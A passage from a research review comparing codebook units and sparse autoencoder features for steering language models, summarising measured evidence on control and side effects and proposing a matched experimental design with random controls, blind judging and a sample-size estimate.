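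The permanent loss comes from making the network run on the codes, not from using discrete units in general. The codebooks of Garg and colleagues and Yu and colleagues sit beside a frozen model, as an SAE does, and TRACE's drawbacks appear only when it edits an activation. *REAL* (2025) trains small codebooks on the outputs of individual attention heads and uses them to find the heads worth steering.

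### What researchers have measured

| Kind of unit | Largest model tested | Evidence on control | Evidence on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook trained into the model (Tamkin and colleagues) | 410 million parameters | topic words in generated text; state swaps in a small machine | accuracy and speed without steering; no fluency or ability scores with steering |
| Codebook beside a frozen model (Garg and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | 7 billion | effect on classifiers of removing a code's direction; no steered text | none from steering |
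| Codebook that selects graded edits (TRACE, Garg and colleagues) | 8 billion | harmful answers and refusals | repetition and broken safe answers; no tests of other tasks |
| Binary autoencoder or transcoder (Quirke and colleagues; Cho and colleagues) | 3 billion (steering: 1 billion) | one classification task, with graded mixtures | reconstruction error; no side effects of steering |
| SAE feature | Claude 3 Sonnet (size not public); open models up to 9 billion | concept, instruction and fluency ratings | knowledge, mathematics, refusals and social bias |

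The evidence on SAE features is much broader than the evidence on codes, and it includes many unfavourable results. Codes have fewer known side effects mainly because they have been tested less.

Garg and colleagues compared codes with SAE features in their classifier test for CLVQ-VAE, the cross-layer codebook. On movie reviews, removing a code's direction lowered accuracy by 13.3% for Llama 2 7B and 30.0% for Qwen2.5 3B. Removing SAE features lowered it by 0.3% for Llama and at most 1.9% for Qwen. The result reversed on news topics with BERT, an older text-encoding model, where removing codes lowered accuracy by 13.0% and removing features from a single-layer SAE lowered it by 64.4%.

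The comparison is hard to interpret because the two removals differ and the test didn't match the amount removed. For the SAE, the researchers removed the *encoder* vectors of the most active features, although those features contribute their decoder vectors. A code stands in for a token's whole activation, so removing its direction may take out a lot of information unrelated to the concept.

No published experiment seems to have steered the text of one model with both trained-in codes and SAE features. Comparing the existing scores can't replace such an experiment, because the topic tests counted words in texts from a small model without chat training, while AxBench rated the answers of larger chat models.

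### A fair test

A fair test would start with one base model and continue its training twice on the same text, once with a codebook and once without, then train an SAE on the version without the codebook. If the two versions were trained differently, the effects of training could be mistaken for differences between codes and SAE features. Both methods should also steer the same part of the model. Tamkin and colleagues steered individual heads, whereas most SAE studies steer the residual stream, so the test would need SAEs trained on the heads' outputs. A codebook beside the frozen model could be a third condition.

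The researchers should choose the concepts before looking at any units, and include both categories and concepts that vary by degree. Each method would get the same labelled examples for finding its units, and if it found none for a concept, that would count as a failure. For the graded concepts, a judge should also rate how positive or formal each text is, to show whether the rating rises steadily with the steering strength or the number of codes.

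Matching the interventions is the hardest part. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds every feature at a fixed strength of 5, which is simple but gives no reason to expect equal effects. Matching the size of the change isn't enough either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared interventions using one feature, three features and random directions. All three lengthened the residual stream by about half and turned it by the same angle, but they caused different kinds of damage. It would be better to match the intended effect. For each number of replaced codes, researchers could use practice prompts to find the SAE strength that produces the concept equally often, then compare the side effects on new prompts. It would also be informative if no strength reached the same rate.

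Both methods need a random control, such as a random code for one and a random direction of the same length for the other. These controls would show how much harm any disturbance of that size causes, but they aren't harmless baselines. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, random directions reduced the text's normal variety of words by about a third.

The same judge should rate every text without knowing which method produced it. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-5.1 compares steered and unsteered outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no difference in how they relate to the feature's concept. Such a comparison accounts for concepts that the model often mentions without steering, but the judge would also have to rate fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction.

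Finally, the researchers should test knowledge and reasoning in both models with steering off and on. The difference between the two unsteered models would show how much performance the codebook permanently takes away, and the drop within each model would show how much is lost by steering. The researchers would also need much larger samples than the 40 or so texts per condition that the topic results suggest. They would need about 390 texts from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 55%.
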